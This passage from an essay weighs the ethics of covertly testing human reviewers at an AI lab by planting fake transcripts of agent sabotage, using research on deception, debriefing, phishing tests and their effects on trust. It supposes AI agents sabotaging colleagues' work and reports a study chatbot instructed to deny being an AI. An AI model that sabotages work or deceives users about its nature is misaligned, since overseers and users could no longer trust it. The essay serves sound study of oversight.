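Suppose the hypothetical lab plants its 50 imitations. How much it deceives its ten reviewers depends on what else it does. At each step, we can ask whether a reviewer comes to believe something false and who caused that belief.

If the lab has told reviewers that it sometimes tests them and withholds only the timing, it hasn't given them a false belief. A reviewer may guess wrongly that there is no test this week, but the lab didn't encourage that guess. This also isn't a deceptive omission in Krawczyk's sense, because the reviewers know they haven't been told the timing. If they have never heard of the tests, however, the lab is relying on a false belief that it knows they hold.

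Tang, Chen and colleagues concealed less than that in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). They gave 22 people 16 tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Participants did half the tasks themselves and supervised a recorded AI agent doing the other half. They knew they were in a study, but the researchers wanted them to behave naturally, so did not tell them it was about manipulation. An ethics review board approved the study.

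Supervised agents avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone did, and two kinds less often. People working alone avoided pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults 33% of the time, compared with 80% for supervised agents. But participants noticed fewer manipulative designs when supervising, partly because they looked only at what the agent was doing. Warning them about manipulation could easily have hidden this effect.

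Hey would not have called this deception, but it was under Oxford's definition and probably under Krawczyk's too, since the researchers withheld the information because it would have changed people's behaviour. The concealment may have been brief, because Tang and colleagues asked about manipulative design after every task, so participants could have guessed the topic after the first one. The missing information was also unlikely to hurt participants, who used invented personal details and could skip any task, but a reviewer at work has less protection.

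Planting an unmarked item goes further, even if nobody mentions it. A fake transcript records things that never happened, so the tester who puts it in the queue is creating evidence for a false belief, which is deception by Mahon's definition. Even Hey's rule arguably covers it, because giving the reviewer a false record amounts to telling them the wrong things.

The test deceives good reviewers more seriously than bad ones. A reviewer who misses the sabotage merely mistakes a fake transcript for a real and harmless one, while a reviewer who catches it wrongly believes that an agent has sabotaged a colleague's work.

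Telling reviewers about the programme makes this deception much weaker. If they know that planted sabotage is far more common than real sabotage, they should assume that any sabotage they find is probably planted. But they may then assume that a real case is planted too.

If the lab worries that its imitations would stand out in the ordinary queue, a manager could ask the reviewers to read an extra batch, supposedly to try out a new summary tool. This is a false cover story, which the University of Edinburgh gives as an example of deception. Here a particular person, the manager, has told the reviewers something untrue. If the manager also believes the story, the testing team has deceived the manager as well as the reviewers. If the lab really is trying out a tool, the manager's statement is true but still misleading, like the explanation for the gold stars.

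A careful reviewer who finds something odd will want to ask the project's owner about it. The lab can then end the test or have somebody play the owner. Economists in the survey rated the use of such actors the most deceptive of the seven practices. If the lab uses an actor, the reviewer is misled about a person as well as a document, and may later wonder which other colleagues were involved.

Finally, the reviewer may ask a manager whether this is a test. If it is and the manager says "this is not a test", that is a lie by any definition. It also makes staff less likely to believe the same statement in a real emergency, when the lab will need them to.

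A lab that plans only to stay silent may end up telling these lies when a reviewer asks a question, as good reviewers do. Before it plants anything, the lab needs to decide how it will respond. It is safer to stop the test and tell the truth. The lab could instead refuse to answer, but it would have to refuse during real incidents too, or the refusal would reveal the test.

### Taking away a choice

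One moral objection to deception is that people might have refused to take part if they had known the truth, which Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes as a serious dilemma. Deceiving them takes away their chance to make that choice.

An employer can answer that reviewers never had this choice, because the lab pays them to read the transcripts it assigns, and reading a fake one is the same work as reading a real one. This is a good answer for the reading itself, but a reviewer who catches a planted item may also cancel their evening plans, accuse the project's owner of carelessness or warn another company. The lab has given them a false reason to do these things, and its right to assign work doesn't include a right to do that. The objection is therefore much weaker if the lab tells reviewers the truth as soon as they raise the alarm.

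Bortolotti and Mameli argue that deceptive research can give participants self-knowledge that helps them make better decisions of their own (quoted in McDermott, 2013, *The Ten Commandments of Experiments*). That might be true of a dramatic experiment such as Stanley Milgram's on obedience. The argument is less convincing here, because each reviewer would see only about five planted items, too few to reveal much about their own ability. The reviewers as a group would learn something useful if the lab shared the results.

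A lab also can't rely much on assuming that its staff would have agreed if asked. A reviewer who objects to a test may be risking a career, while a student who walks out of an experiment loses an hour's pay. Even actual consent from staff would therefore be weaker evidence of willingness than consent from a volunteer.

### Weighing the harm prevented

The benefits of deception may be large enough to justify overriding people's choices. According to McDermott, the psychologist Larry Christensen argued that leaving important social problems unstudied is more unethical than deceiving participants. The argument seems even stronger in tests for AI sabotage, because a lab would temporarily mislead ten well-paid people, while the harm it hopes to prevent could affect many others.

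The possibility that missed sabotage could be catastrophic seems to justify almost anything. It makes a false colleague and a false assurance look minor, but it would do the same for much worse treatment of the reviewers. The people who decide whether the deception is justified may also want a particular answer. Hertwig and Ortmann call this a moral hazard because experimenters get the benefits of deception, such as cheaper studies and quicker publication, while the loss of trust also affects other researchers.

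Psychology's record supports this worry. The APA's rule should make deception a last resort, but Hertwig and Ortmann found deception in 63 of the 117 studies published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2002. They also note that economists have studied some of the same questions without deceiving anyone. A safety team that wants a striking figure for its next report has a similar incentive to overlook methods that don't require deception.

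A supporter of covert testing can accept all this and still defend some tests, by counting only the benefit that comes from the concealment. Roughly,

benefit of concealment = p × H

where p is the probability that the covert result leads the lab to a better decision than an open test would have, and H is the harm that the better decision prevents. A huge H does not help if p is close to zero. If reviewers have already failed an announced test, or the lab will add another safeguard whatever the result, concealment achieves almost nothing. But suppose a lab is about to rely on human review to contain a dangerous model, and its reviewers did well in an open exercise. A covert test could then change an important decision, and p might be substantial.

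This seems to be the best argument for covert testing. To rely on it, a lab would have to say in advance which decision depends on the result. It should also explain to somebody outside the testing team why a known programme with secret timing wouldn't be enough. Hertwig and Ortmann similarly propose that journal editors ask researchers why they can't use the honest designs that others have used. An AI lab has a stronger reason to test than a curious academic, because its own product creates the danger, but this reason counts for little if the lab would ignore a bad result.

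### Betraying trust

Deception can seem wrong even when it leaves people better off. Gneezy imagines an experimenter who promises to toss a coin to decide whether participants win $10, then skips the toss and tells everyone they have won. One explanation for why this seems wrong is that the experimenter took advantage of the participants' trust.

Surprise tests don't have to betray anyone's trust in this way. Airport screeners regularly see fictional weapons, but they know about the practice and accept it as part of their job. A lab that asks its reviewers to treat every sign of sabotage as urgent, and has never mentioned tests, has given them good reason to think that the signs are real. It is responsible for this even if it never explicitly promised that every transcript was real.

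This objection has more force when an employer deceives its staff than in a university experiment. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues spent about an hour with the researchers, whereas a reviewer may work for the same managers for years. Safety also depends on reviewers trusting their managers. Reviewers will flag less if they don't believe a manager who says that honest false alarms won't count against them. The possibility of large-scale harm is therefore a reason not to lie to the people who are supposed to prevent it, as well as a reason for testing.

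The deception may also harm other teams at the lab. Hertwig and Ortmann describe participants' trust in experimenters as a common good that a few people can use up for everyone. If one team tells reviewers a false cover story, the reviewers may not believe another team that really does want to try out a summary tool.

### Accepting tests by taking the job

An overseer's job is to catch sabotage, so perhaps anyone who takes it accepts that the employer will check whether they can do it. Similarly, a night guard would have little reason to complain if the building's owner checked that the doors were locked.

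But people can only accept what they have some reason to expect. No AI lab appears to have published a covert test of its reviewers, so a new reviewer has no established custom to rely on. The lab can reply that the reviewer doesn't need one, because the purpose of the job makes the need for tests obvious. A sensible person would expect more testing when a missed case could do more harm.

This reply creates a problem for the lab. The lab loses little by mentioning tests on the first day if reviewers already expect them. But if mentioning tests would change how reviewers work for months, they probably weren't expecting them, and it is hard to see how they had accepted them. The lab can partly answer this, because people can know something without having it in mind. A reviewer might readily agree that tests are part of the job, seldom think about them, and read more carefully after a reminder.

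Taking the job is therefore a reasonable basis for keeping the timing secret, and perhaps for planting unmarked items, but it can't justify the lies. Someone who agrees to have their work checked has not agreed to let a colleague put on an act in front of them, a manager answer a direct question falsely, or the lab use a handful of planted items to decide their pay.

The argument is weakest for the many people at a lab who oversee AI systems only as an incidental part of their work. An engineer hired to write software did not apply for an oversight job and has accepted much less than a full-time reviewer has.

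## Harm to the people deceived and what debriefing repairs

A covert test can hurt even a reviewer who agreed in advance that the lab could run such tests. The usual remedy is debriefing, in which the testers tell participants afterwards what they did and why, and deal with any harm. Psychologists have relied on it since the 1960s, mostly without checking whether it works. Those who did check found that it usually helps but often leaves a good part of the harm unrepaired.

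### Who gets hurt, and when

Debriefing can relieve a reviewer whom the test distressed, but it can also harm one who missed the planted item. Suppose two reviewers at a hypothetical lab read the same planted transcript, in which an agent seems to have sabotaged a colleague's project. The first notices the sabotage, stays late to work out how far the damage goes, and sleeps badly. For this reviewer, the truth will come as a relief. The second notices nothing and goes home in a good mood, then feels ashamed when the lab explains what happened.

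Either of them may also be angry at having been fooled, including the one who did well. In *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, researchers asked doctors and patients how they would feel about a trial that temporarily misled its participants. One family doctor expected to be furious on finding out, because taking part in a trial involves trusting the people who run it. Predictions about an imagined trial are weak evidence of how people would react to a real one, but these suggest that people can resent a deception that did them no other harm.

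Debriefing a reviewer cannot prevent damage to their career, because that depends on what managers do with the test result. Trust in the employer is also hard to restore this way, since the explanation comes from the people who deceived the reviewer.

A lab can cause distress without deceiving anyone. For the doctoral thesis *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, Miketta (2018) showed people very unpleasant film clips in a study that involved no deception. Their symptoms of stress fell sharply over the next 20 days but did not quite disappear. An announced drill could also upset people if its story were frightening enough, so being honest about a test does not by itself make its content acceptable.

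### Milgram's participants

The best-known dispute about such harm concerns Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) described how an experimenter ordered participants to punish a "learner" with increasingly severe electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. The machine had 30 switches, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the last switch and 14 refused at some point.

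In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind accused Milgram of subjecting his participants to unethical levels of stress, humiliation and loss of dignity. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, Milgram replied that the stress was unexpected and asked whether anyone would have objected if all the participants had stopped at the first sign of discomfort. That is a fair point about his intentions before the first session, but it doesn't explain why he continued the sessions once the stress was obvious.

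Milgram's other defence was that the participants had been debriefed. In the usual account, repeated in Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, the experimenters told participants the truth immediately and reassured those who had obeyed that their behaviour was normal. They later sent everyone a written report and a questionnaire. Of those who replied, 43% said they were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. Participants who had obeyed and those who had refused gave similar answers.

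Participants who say they were glad to have taken part may still have been harmed. People may value an experience that upset them badly, and those who went through something painful have a reason to decide it was worth it. Their answers do count against the idea that most participants felt lasting resentment.

The psychologist Gina Perry, who later researched Milgram's archive, concluded in *Behind the Shock Machine* that most participants did not get the full truth before they left. Many went home believing that they had hurt somebody, and some learned otherwise only when the report arrived months later. If Perry is right, Milgram defended the experiments by citing a full debriefing that most participants did not receive at the time.

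Even a prompt and complete debriefing would have left the obedient participants with the unwelcome knowledge that they had been willing to give shocks they believed were real.

### Correcting the belief and relieving the distress

The word "debriefing" comes from the British military, which used it in the Second World War for questioning pilots after a mission. Miketta traces its first published use in psychology to Milgram's reply to Baumrind. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) explain that the two main goals of debriefing are to "dehoax" participants, so that they know the facts, and to undo any harm the deception caused. Professional codes now generally require debriefing, but practice varies. Some early textbook writers thought it should ideally take longer than the experiment. When Sharpe and Faye surveyed researchers who had published in a journal on traumatic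 stress in 2006 and 2007, 46% admitted that they had not debriefed participants at all.

Telling people the facts after a deception doesn't always undo its effects, as Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) showed in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. In two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, they asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then told them that they had done well or badly. The researchers had assigned these results at random in advance, and they then explained this thoroughly. Participants who had heard that they were bad at the task still rated their own ability lower than those who had heard that they were good at it.

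A common explanation is that people who get a bad result look for reasons for it. Someone might remember misjudging a friend and conclude that they have never been perceptive. The researcher can withdraw the result, but the participant still has the real memory and the conclusion they drew from it.

Ross and colleagues had more success with process debriefing, in which they told participants that impressions tend to survive after their basis has gone and discussed how this happens. This was generally enough to remove people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. Miketta recounts that in 2007 McFarland and colleagues told participants both that their score was invented and that the test measured no real ability. This worked better still, and was the only version that stopped people brooding. People who hear only that their score was false may go on wondering what their real score was.

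People who watched the experiment by Ross and colleagues also kept their false impressions. In a later study by Guenther and Alicke, observers believed a bad result more firmly after it was withdrawn than the people it was about did. A reviewer's manager is an observer too. A manager who hears that a reviewer failed, and the next day that the item was defective, may keep doubting the reviewer's ability after the reviewer has stopped doubting it.

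Reviewers who catch a planted item are left with different false beliefs, about the agent and perhaps about the colleague whose project it was. Studies of false memories are a rough guide to how well such beliefs can be reversed, though an hour's belief about a transcript should be easier to correct than a false childhood memory. Greene and colleagues describe an experiment that used strong suggestion to implant memories of childhood events, after which 56% of participants reported a false memory. Once participants were told how memory can mislead people, 23% still reported one, and a larger share still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it. Some people also keep a vivid memory of something they no longer believe, which is less worrying because belief seems to influence behaviour more than memory does.

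Feelings caused by the deception may also remain after the facts are corrected. Dimofte (2019), in *Affective Debriefing in Experimental Consumer Research Employing Deception*, found that factual explanations did not fully undo the false impressions from an experiment, and that adding information with the opposite emotional slant helped. A lab could do this honestly by telling the reviewer how the colleague had in fact kept the project safe, but it shouldn't invent praise.

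### How much does a debriefing repair?

Some studies suggest that there is little to repair. *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (Smith and Richardson, 1983) surveyed 464 undergraduates who had taken part in psychology experiments that term. The deceived students rated their experience more positively than the others did. Among students who felt that an experiment had harmed them, an effective debriefing seemed to remove the bad effects.

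This was a survey, so the comparison may not be fair. Experiments that use deception are often more interesting, and students who weren't very upset may have been readier to call their debriefing effective. In *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception. Reply to Rubin* (1985), Smith and Richardson pointed out that they had studied students' overall impressions of research, not the effects of any particular manipulation.

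In *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013) examined the effects of misleading task instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by an experimenter. The unprofessional behaviour hurt participants' mood and their trust in researchers, but the instructions and false feedback hurt neither. For a lab that plans its deception carefully, unprofessional conduct, such as laughing about the deception in the corridor, may therefore be a greater concern than the deception itself.

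On the other side, *Debriefed but still troubled?* (Miketta and Friese, 2019) reports six studies in which participants got false feedback about their intelligence, or about how attractive and likeable they were. Miketta's thesis describes the first five in detail. In the first, students tried 12 word puzzles, most of them nearly impossible, which they thought were an IQ test that predicted academic success. The experimenter marked the answers in red pen, expressed surprise at how few were right, and handed over a fake journal article that gave the average score as 7.2. The participants' real average was 1.25. A comparison group tried easier puzzles and got no score.

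Half the participants then answered questions about their mood and self-esteem before the debriefing, and half afterwards. The researchers used McFarland's version of it and told participants that both the test and their score were worthless. If the debriefing worked, those who answered afterwards should have felt as good as people who had never received bad news.

Miketta pooled the results across studies. The effect sizes below are values of d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The first three rows combine measures of mood, self-esteem and how people saw themselves.

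| Comparison | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bad feedback, no debriefing yet, against good or no feedback | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.86 |
| Bad feedback and a written debriefing, against good or no feedback | 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.83 |
| Bad feedback with a written debriefing, against bad feedback without one | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.42 |
| Bad feedback against good or no feedback, hours or days after everyone's debriefing | 1.00 | 0.58 to 1.42 |

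If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.65 means about 74% of the comparison group felt better than the average person who got bad feedback. After a written debriefing, the figure was still about 71%, while a complete repair would have brought it down to 50%. Neither a spoken debriefing nor having participants write an essay affirming their own values solved the problem.

These figures probably make debriefing look somewhat less effective than it is. In the studies of attractiveness, the comparison group had received flattering feedback, so part of the gap came from that group's pleasure at being complimented. The large effect in the last row comes from questions about the experiment itself, such as whether people had liked it and what they thought of the experimenter. It shows that they still resented the experience, but not that their self-esteem was still low. The written debriefing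 was also short, and participants in the first study took about 50 seconds to read it.

The sixth study, reported in the published article, tested a long and thorough personal debriefing, which reduced the harm more than any other version. Miketta and Friese concluded that every version helped at least a little, although some emotional effects lasted two weeks or longer. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) similarly report that most of the early research found that standard debriefings generally failed to correct the influence of a deception completely.

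The three groups of researchers may not really disagree. Smith and Richardson asked students what they thought of being in experiments, and students can think well of the experience overall even if one experiment upset them. Boynton and colleagues found no harm from false feedback in their experiment, but the harm presumably depends on what the feedback is about. Being told that you are bad at an unfamiliar puzzle matters less than being told that you are unintelligent. Telling a professional reviewer that they missed the sabotage is much closer to the second, because it concerns the skill they are paid for and comes from their employer.

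### A miss that really happened

In all these experiments, the researchers could take back the bad news because it was false. A reviewer who misses planted sabotage gets bad news that is true, because they read the transcript and passed it as harmless, even though the sabotage was staged. In this respect the reviewer is more like Milgram's obedient participants than like the students who failed an impossible IQ test. The lab can correct the reviewer's beliefs about the transcript, but it can't take back what they learned about their own work.

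Debriefing can still correct what a reviewer concludes from missing a planted item. A reviewer who misses one may decide that they are bad at the job, but five items are too few to show that. Suppose all ten reviewers are equally good and each has a true miss rate of 30%. The chance that a given reviewer catches all five of their planted items is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so around eight of the ten will miss at least one. One or two will miss three or more by chance.

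The lab can truthfully tell reviewers that their individual scores mean very little, much as McFarland told participants, but only if it treats the scores that way. A reviewer who is told this and later finds the score mentioned in an annual appraisal has been deceived again, during the debriefing that was supposed to repair the first deception.

The lab should not expect this explanation to remove all the shame. Miketta and Friese told participants that their test was worthless, and many still felt worse than the comparison group. Nor should the lab tell comforting lies, such as saying that everybody missed the item when four people caught it. Oklahoma State University advises researchers who have deceived people to "dehoax with dignity" and to persuade participants that the situation caused their behaviour, not some flaw in them. The first part is always good advice for debriefing reviewers,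 and the second is good advice as far as it is true. Much of it is true here, because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

It is better to tell all ten reviewers that the test took place and how they did as a group, and let each decide whether to see their own results, than to keep their misses from them. The argument for not telling them is that a reviewer who never learns of a miss never feels ashamed of it, and Chapman University (2022) allows researchers to skip the debriefing when it might cause more harm than the deception did. That argument is less persuasive if the testing team has a file showing who missed what, because the reviewer then has an interest in knowing about it and may well hear of it from someone else.

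### Revealing the truth in stages

Most guidance recommends revealing the deception gradually. Under Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure*, the researcher first gently asks participants whether they suspected anything, and what, and only then explains the deception. Their answers show whether the deception worked, and participants who did suspect something can say so before it sounds like an excuse.

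In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) deceived 22 adults over about a month of chats with "Day", a companion chatbot they had built. The consent form said that Day was an AI that imitated human behaviour, but not that it had hidden instructions either to press people to go deeper into a subject or to keep changing it. The researchers had also told the model to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

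The 40-minute interview at the end had three stages. For the first 20 minutes, participants went through their own chat history and pointed out whatever struck them, while the interviewer revealed nothing. For the next 10 minutes, they read anonymous extracts from other people's chats, and some began to spot patterns. The interviewer then showed them Day's instructions and the profile Day had built of each of them. Finally, the researchers explained the deception and the reasons for it, invited questions, and let participants withdraw their data or keep a copy.

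Because participants gave their own account first, the researchers learned what they had believed before hindsight could change it. A lab would likewise learn more by asking a reviewer "What did you make of this transcript?" before revealing that it was planted. Even with this staging, some participants were disenchanted to find that somebody had been directing Day, though others felt empowered by seeing how it worked. The staging itself also involved some concealment, because the researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they would be reading one another's chats.

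The right to withdraw data is harder for a lab to copy from university research. When a participant withdraws from a university study, the researchers lose one data point. At a lab, the reviewers who missed the most have the most reason to withdraw, and their withdrawal could make human review look safer than it is. Suppose the ten reviewers miss 15 of 50 planted items, and three of them account for nine of the misses. If those three withdraw, the rest have missed 6 of 35, and the miss rate falls from 30% to 17%. The lab could instead let reviewers withdraw their names, so that their misses would still count towards the total but nobody could trace them to a person.

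### Fake emails from the security team

Employers already test their staff covertly on a large scale with simulated phishing. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In a simulation, the employer's security team sends a harmless imitation and records who clicks. Those who click usually land on a page that reveals the trick and gives some advice, so the debriefing is automatic and happens within seconds.

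Two large trials suggest that employees get very little in return for being deceived in phishing tests, which employers often justify as training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The advice people received after clicking did not make them more resistant to later phishing emails, and may have made them more susceptible. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated campaigns to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. The failure rate was only 1.7% lower among those who received training than among those who did not. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page.

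A phishing simulation can still be worth running as a measurement, and Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails helped detect real attacks. But an AI lab shouldn't count training as a benefit of a covert test without checking that reviewers learn from it. Showing people a page of tips at the moment they fail seems to be a poor way to teach them, and it is also a poor debriefing if they close the page straight away.

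Ho and colleagues also found that the share of people who clicked depended heavily on the subject of the message. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about updating an email password, compared with about 31% for one about a change to the holiday policy. A security team that wants to catch people therefore has a reason to write about whatever its colleagues care about most. In 2020 two American companies went too far with such tests. In September, Tribune Publishing, a newspaper group that had cut pay and jobs, emailed staff a promise of bonuses worth thousands of dollars. In December the internet company GoDaddy offered its employees a $650 holiday bonus and asked for their details. About 500 people responded, and two days later the company told them that they had failed a phishing test. Both companies apologised after employees protested.

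The bonus emails made the security teams' tests more realistic, since criminals use exactly this kind of bait, but they also caused a harm that debriefing can't repair even in principle. In most deceptions the truth is a relief, as when people learn that nobody received a shock or that no agent attacked the project. Here it was bad news, because employees had believed for two days that they would get $650 before Christmas, and correcting that belief meant telling them they wouldn't. A lab can avoid this harm by asking how a reviewer will feel on learning that each planted item isn't real. Imitation sabotage passes easily, since everyone would rather it were fake, but a cover story that picks a reviewer for a prestigious new project fails because the truth will disappoint them.

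### The drill at the Hawthorn Center

A covert test at work may do its worst harm before anyone can explain it. On 21 December 2022 the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, held an unannounced armed-intruder drill. Staff and patients believed gunmen were in the building. They hid, messaged their families and called 911, and armed police responded. Employees and patients' families sued, and Michigan later agreed to pay $13 million to settle.

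Few reviewers will fear for their lives over a suspicious transcript, as people might over a gunman. The case is still useful because many of its failures could also happen, in less terrible form, at a lab. The people in charge exposed children to the test, though the children had no part in the procedures it was testing. They also set off a real emergency response. Relatives who received frightened messages were outside the building, so no debriefing held there could reach them. By the time people learned that it was a drill, they had already been through the experience they sued over.

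The hospital also had little to gain from the surprise, since an announced drill can show whether people know the procedure, whether the doors lock and whether the alarm is audible everywhere. A lab would be doing the equivalent if it raised a fake alarm that an agent was attacking a hospital's computers, then waited an hour to see who shut the agent down. Someone on the night shift would spend that hour thinking patients might die, and might phone the hospital. An announced shutdown drill would spare staff that distress.

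### What to tell a reviewer, and when

When to debrief a reviewer depends on whether they caught the planted item. A reviewer who raises the alarm should be told the truth immediately, because the result is already known and waiting would only add to their distress. If the reviewer has already told anyone else, the lab has to tell those people too.

A reviewer who misses a planted item isn't distressed yet, so a short delay in debriefing harms them less. Researchers also sometimes delay debriefing to avoid spoiling later tests. But the usual expectation is stricter, and the University of Arizona's *Deception Research* (2022) says that researchers should generally debrief participants immediately after they take part. A lab that plants items over a year can't debrief reviewers immediately after every miss without revealing the programme. It should at least fix a date beforehand and tell all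 the reviewers on the same day, before any manager sees the results.

The conversation should be in person and unhurried, since the long personal version worked best for Miketta and Friese. Someone the reviewer respects should lead it, and it shouldn't be the reviewer's line manager, who has too much power over them for a frank exchange. After asking what the reviewer made of the transcript, that person might say something like this to a reviewer who has chosen to see their results:

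"We planted this transcript. No agent sabotaged the project, and its owner did nothing wrong. We didn't tell you because we needed to know how well review works on an ordinary day before we rely on it for the next model. You passed the transcript as harmless. So did three other people who saw something similar, and we can't judge any one reviewer from five items. Your manager will see the team's total but not your score."

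Every sentence of the debriefing has to be true, so the lab must settle the facts behind it before the test starts. The debriefing should name the person who approved the deception, so that an angry reviewer knows where to complain. Warning reviewers that a bad impression can persist even after they learn what caused it also helps. College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #14 Deception in Research w/ Sample Debriefing Scripts* includes this among the things participants should learn from a debriefing. A reviewer who is still uneasy about a colleague's project the following week will then know why and can discount the feeling.

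The lab should apologise for the deception without implying that the reviewer's anger is a misunderstanding. Some people will understand the reasons and still object, and the lab should record their objections along with the results. The effects in Miketta and Friese's studies could last two weeks or more, so someone should speak to each reviewer again about a fortnight later. A good first question is whether they have hesitated to flag anything since.

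## How one deception affects later tests and real alarms

A debriefed reviewer goes back to the same queue knowing that the lab sometimes puts fake transcripts in it. That may change how they read the next transcript and whether they believe what a manager tells them next. Researchers call it contamination when being deceived, or just hearing about a deception, changes how people behave later. At a lab, contamination could make the next test misleading. It could also defeat the purpose of testing by making somebody slow to act on real sabotage.

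### Trust as shared property

Economists object to lying to participants mainly because it damages trust that other researchers rely on. Many researchers draw on the same participant pool, so one who deceives people suffers only part of the resulting harm and has a reason to deceive even when researchers as a group would rather preserve that trust.

Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, describe this as a game in which the experimenter chooses whether to be honest and the participant chooses whether to believe. If the two meet only once, the experimenter may gain by deceiving, and a participant who realises this should be suspicious from the start. In practice, people are often more trusting at first than this reasoning suggests. In one two-round trust game, players often gave others the benefit of the doubt in the first round, but those who were let down typically made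 sure it didn't happen again.

The psychologist Herbert Kelman gave a similar warning in 1967, when deception was spreading quickly through social psychology. Kelman accepted that psychologists probably couldn't study some important problems without deception, as Hertwig and Ortmann note elsewhere. But he feared that participants would come to expect it. Even if they didn't know what an experiment was about, they would know that "it is not what the experimenter says it is". Deception then stops working even for the people who use it, because participants act on their own guesses.

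Whether Kelman and the economists were right depends on whether deceived people become more suspicious, whether suspicious people behave differently, and whether the difference is enough to change a researcher's conclusions. People on both sides of the debate often treat these as one question, but the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

### Do deceived people become more suspicious?

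The best evidence that deception makes people more suspicious of later experiments comes from a study by Epley and Huff, included in Ortmann and Hertwig's review. Participants took a reading test and got invented scores. Epley and Huff then told half of them about the deception. Those who were told expected to be more suspicious in future experiments, and the effect lasted for three months. Their opinion of psychologists did not seem to suffer. In another study from the review, Krupat and Garonzik questioned 255 psychology students and found that a single experience of deception was enough to make them expect more.

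Epley and Huff found that debriefing made people suspicious, which is awkward for a lab that relies on debriefing to repair harm. But not telling reviewers about the deception would not repair any harm, and they might find out anyway.

Other researchers have looked for the same effect by asking people whether they had been deceived before. According to a summary by the Psychonomic Society, Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools for a study that used no deception, and found that people who had experienced deception before were no more suspicious than the rest. But in two studies with more than 2,000 online workers, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, 2022) found that those who reported past deception were more suspicious. Both teams relied on people's memories, and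 naturally suspicious people may remember more deceptions. Epley and Huff controlled who learned of the deception, so their result deserves more weight.

Suspicion is also hard to measure. In 1967 the psychologist Lawrence Stricker found that only 16 of 88 deception studies had tried to measure it. In those 16, the median share of participants who were suspicious was 4%, but later researchers who used different criteria typically found between a third and two thirds. Checks for suspicion may have become rarer since then. In two analyses described by the Association for Psychological Science, 31% of deception studies from 1979 reported such a check, compared with 13% in a later sample.

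Participants don't always answer these checks honestly either. In two experiments by Newberry, an accomplice told participants about the study beforehand, and 30% to 80% of them, depending on the conditions, later denied having heard anything. A lab that asks its reviewers "Did you suspect a test?" should assume that some who suspected one will say no.

### Do suspicious people behave differently?

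Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested the economists' rule directly in *To deceive or not to deceive*. They invited 261 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, to play a trust game. One player decided how much of $20 to send to a partner, the researchers tripled it, and the partner decided how much to send back. For 132 participants, the partner was another person. The other 129 were told the same, but their partner was a computer program that imitated earlier players. The researchers told this second group the truth while they waited to be paid.

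A few weeks later, all 261 participants got an invitation to what looked like an unrelated experiment by a different researcher, with an extra $10 for coming. The 142 who returned divided $20 between themselves and a stranger, and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. They also made ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble became steadily more attractive, so a consistent player would switch to it once and stay with it.

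| | Deceived earlier | Not deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned for the second experiment | 51% | 58% |
| Women who returned | 43% | 66% |
| Men who returned | 65% | 48% |
| Average amount kept out of $20 | $14.92 | $14.58 |
| Betrayed their partner | 68% | 65% |
| Chose inconsistently between gambles | 14% | 3% |

Jamison and colleagues had expected deceived people to suspect that their new partners were also computers, and so to keep more money and betray more often. Overall, neither difference was significant. Behaviour changed most clearly in the gambles, where nine of the 65 deceived people chose inconsistently, compared with two of the other 77. The deceived people may have stopped taking experiments seriously. Or perhaps people who hadn't really understood the deception were both more willing to return and more easily confused by the gambles. Because so many people did not return for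 the second experiment, the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

Of the differences in who returned, only the one for women remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Jamison and colleagues discussed their results with psychologists and economists, and both groups thought the data supported what they already believed.

In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) tested the effects of direct experience of deception in one experiment and indirect exposure to it in another, and concluded that neither significantly affected the validity of experimental results. According to Rahwan and colleagues, this work replicated the Berkeley study but lost only 8% of participants between the two stages, and found no differences in behaviour. The odd choices at Berkeley may therefore have resulted more from which participants returned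 than from the deception.

Krasnow and colleagues also found no sign that suspicious people played economic games differently. They calculated that the data favoured no effect over an effect by more than 30 to one. Rahwan and colleagues measured honesty by paying people according to the coin flips and die rolls they reported. Past deception made no difference to how much people cheated, even when the researchers tried to provoke suspicion by announcing that the study was about "Juggling Clowns".

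The results are different for conformity experiments, which measure how far people go along with a group, often one made up of the researcher's accomplices. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 such experiments that compared suspicious participants with trusting ones. In ten of them, the suspicious participants conformed less. Where the effect size could be calculated, it was medium to large. The other four showed no significant difference.

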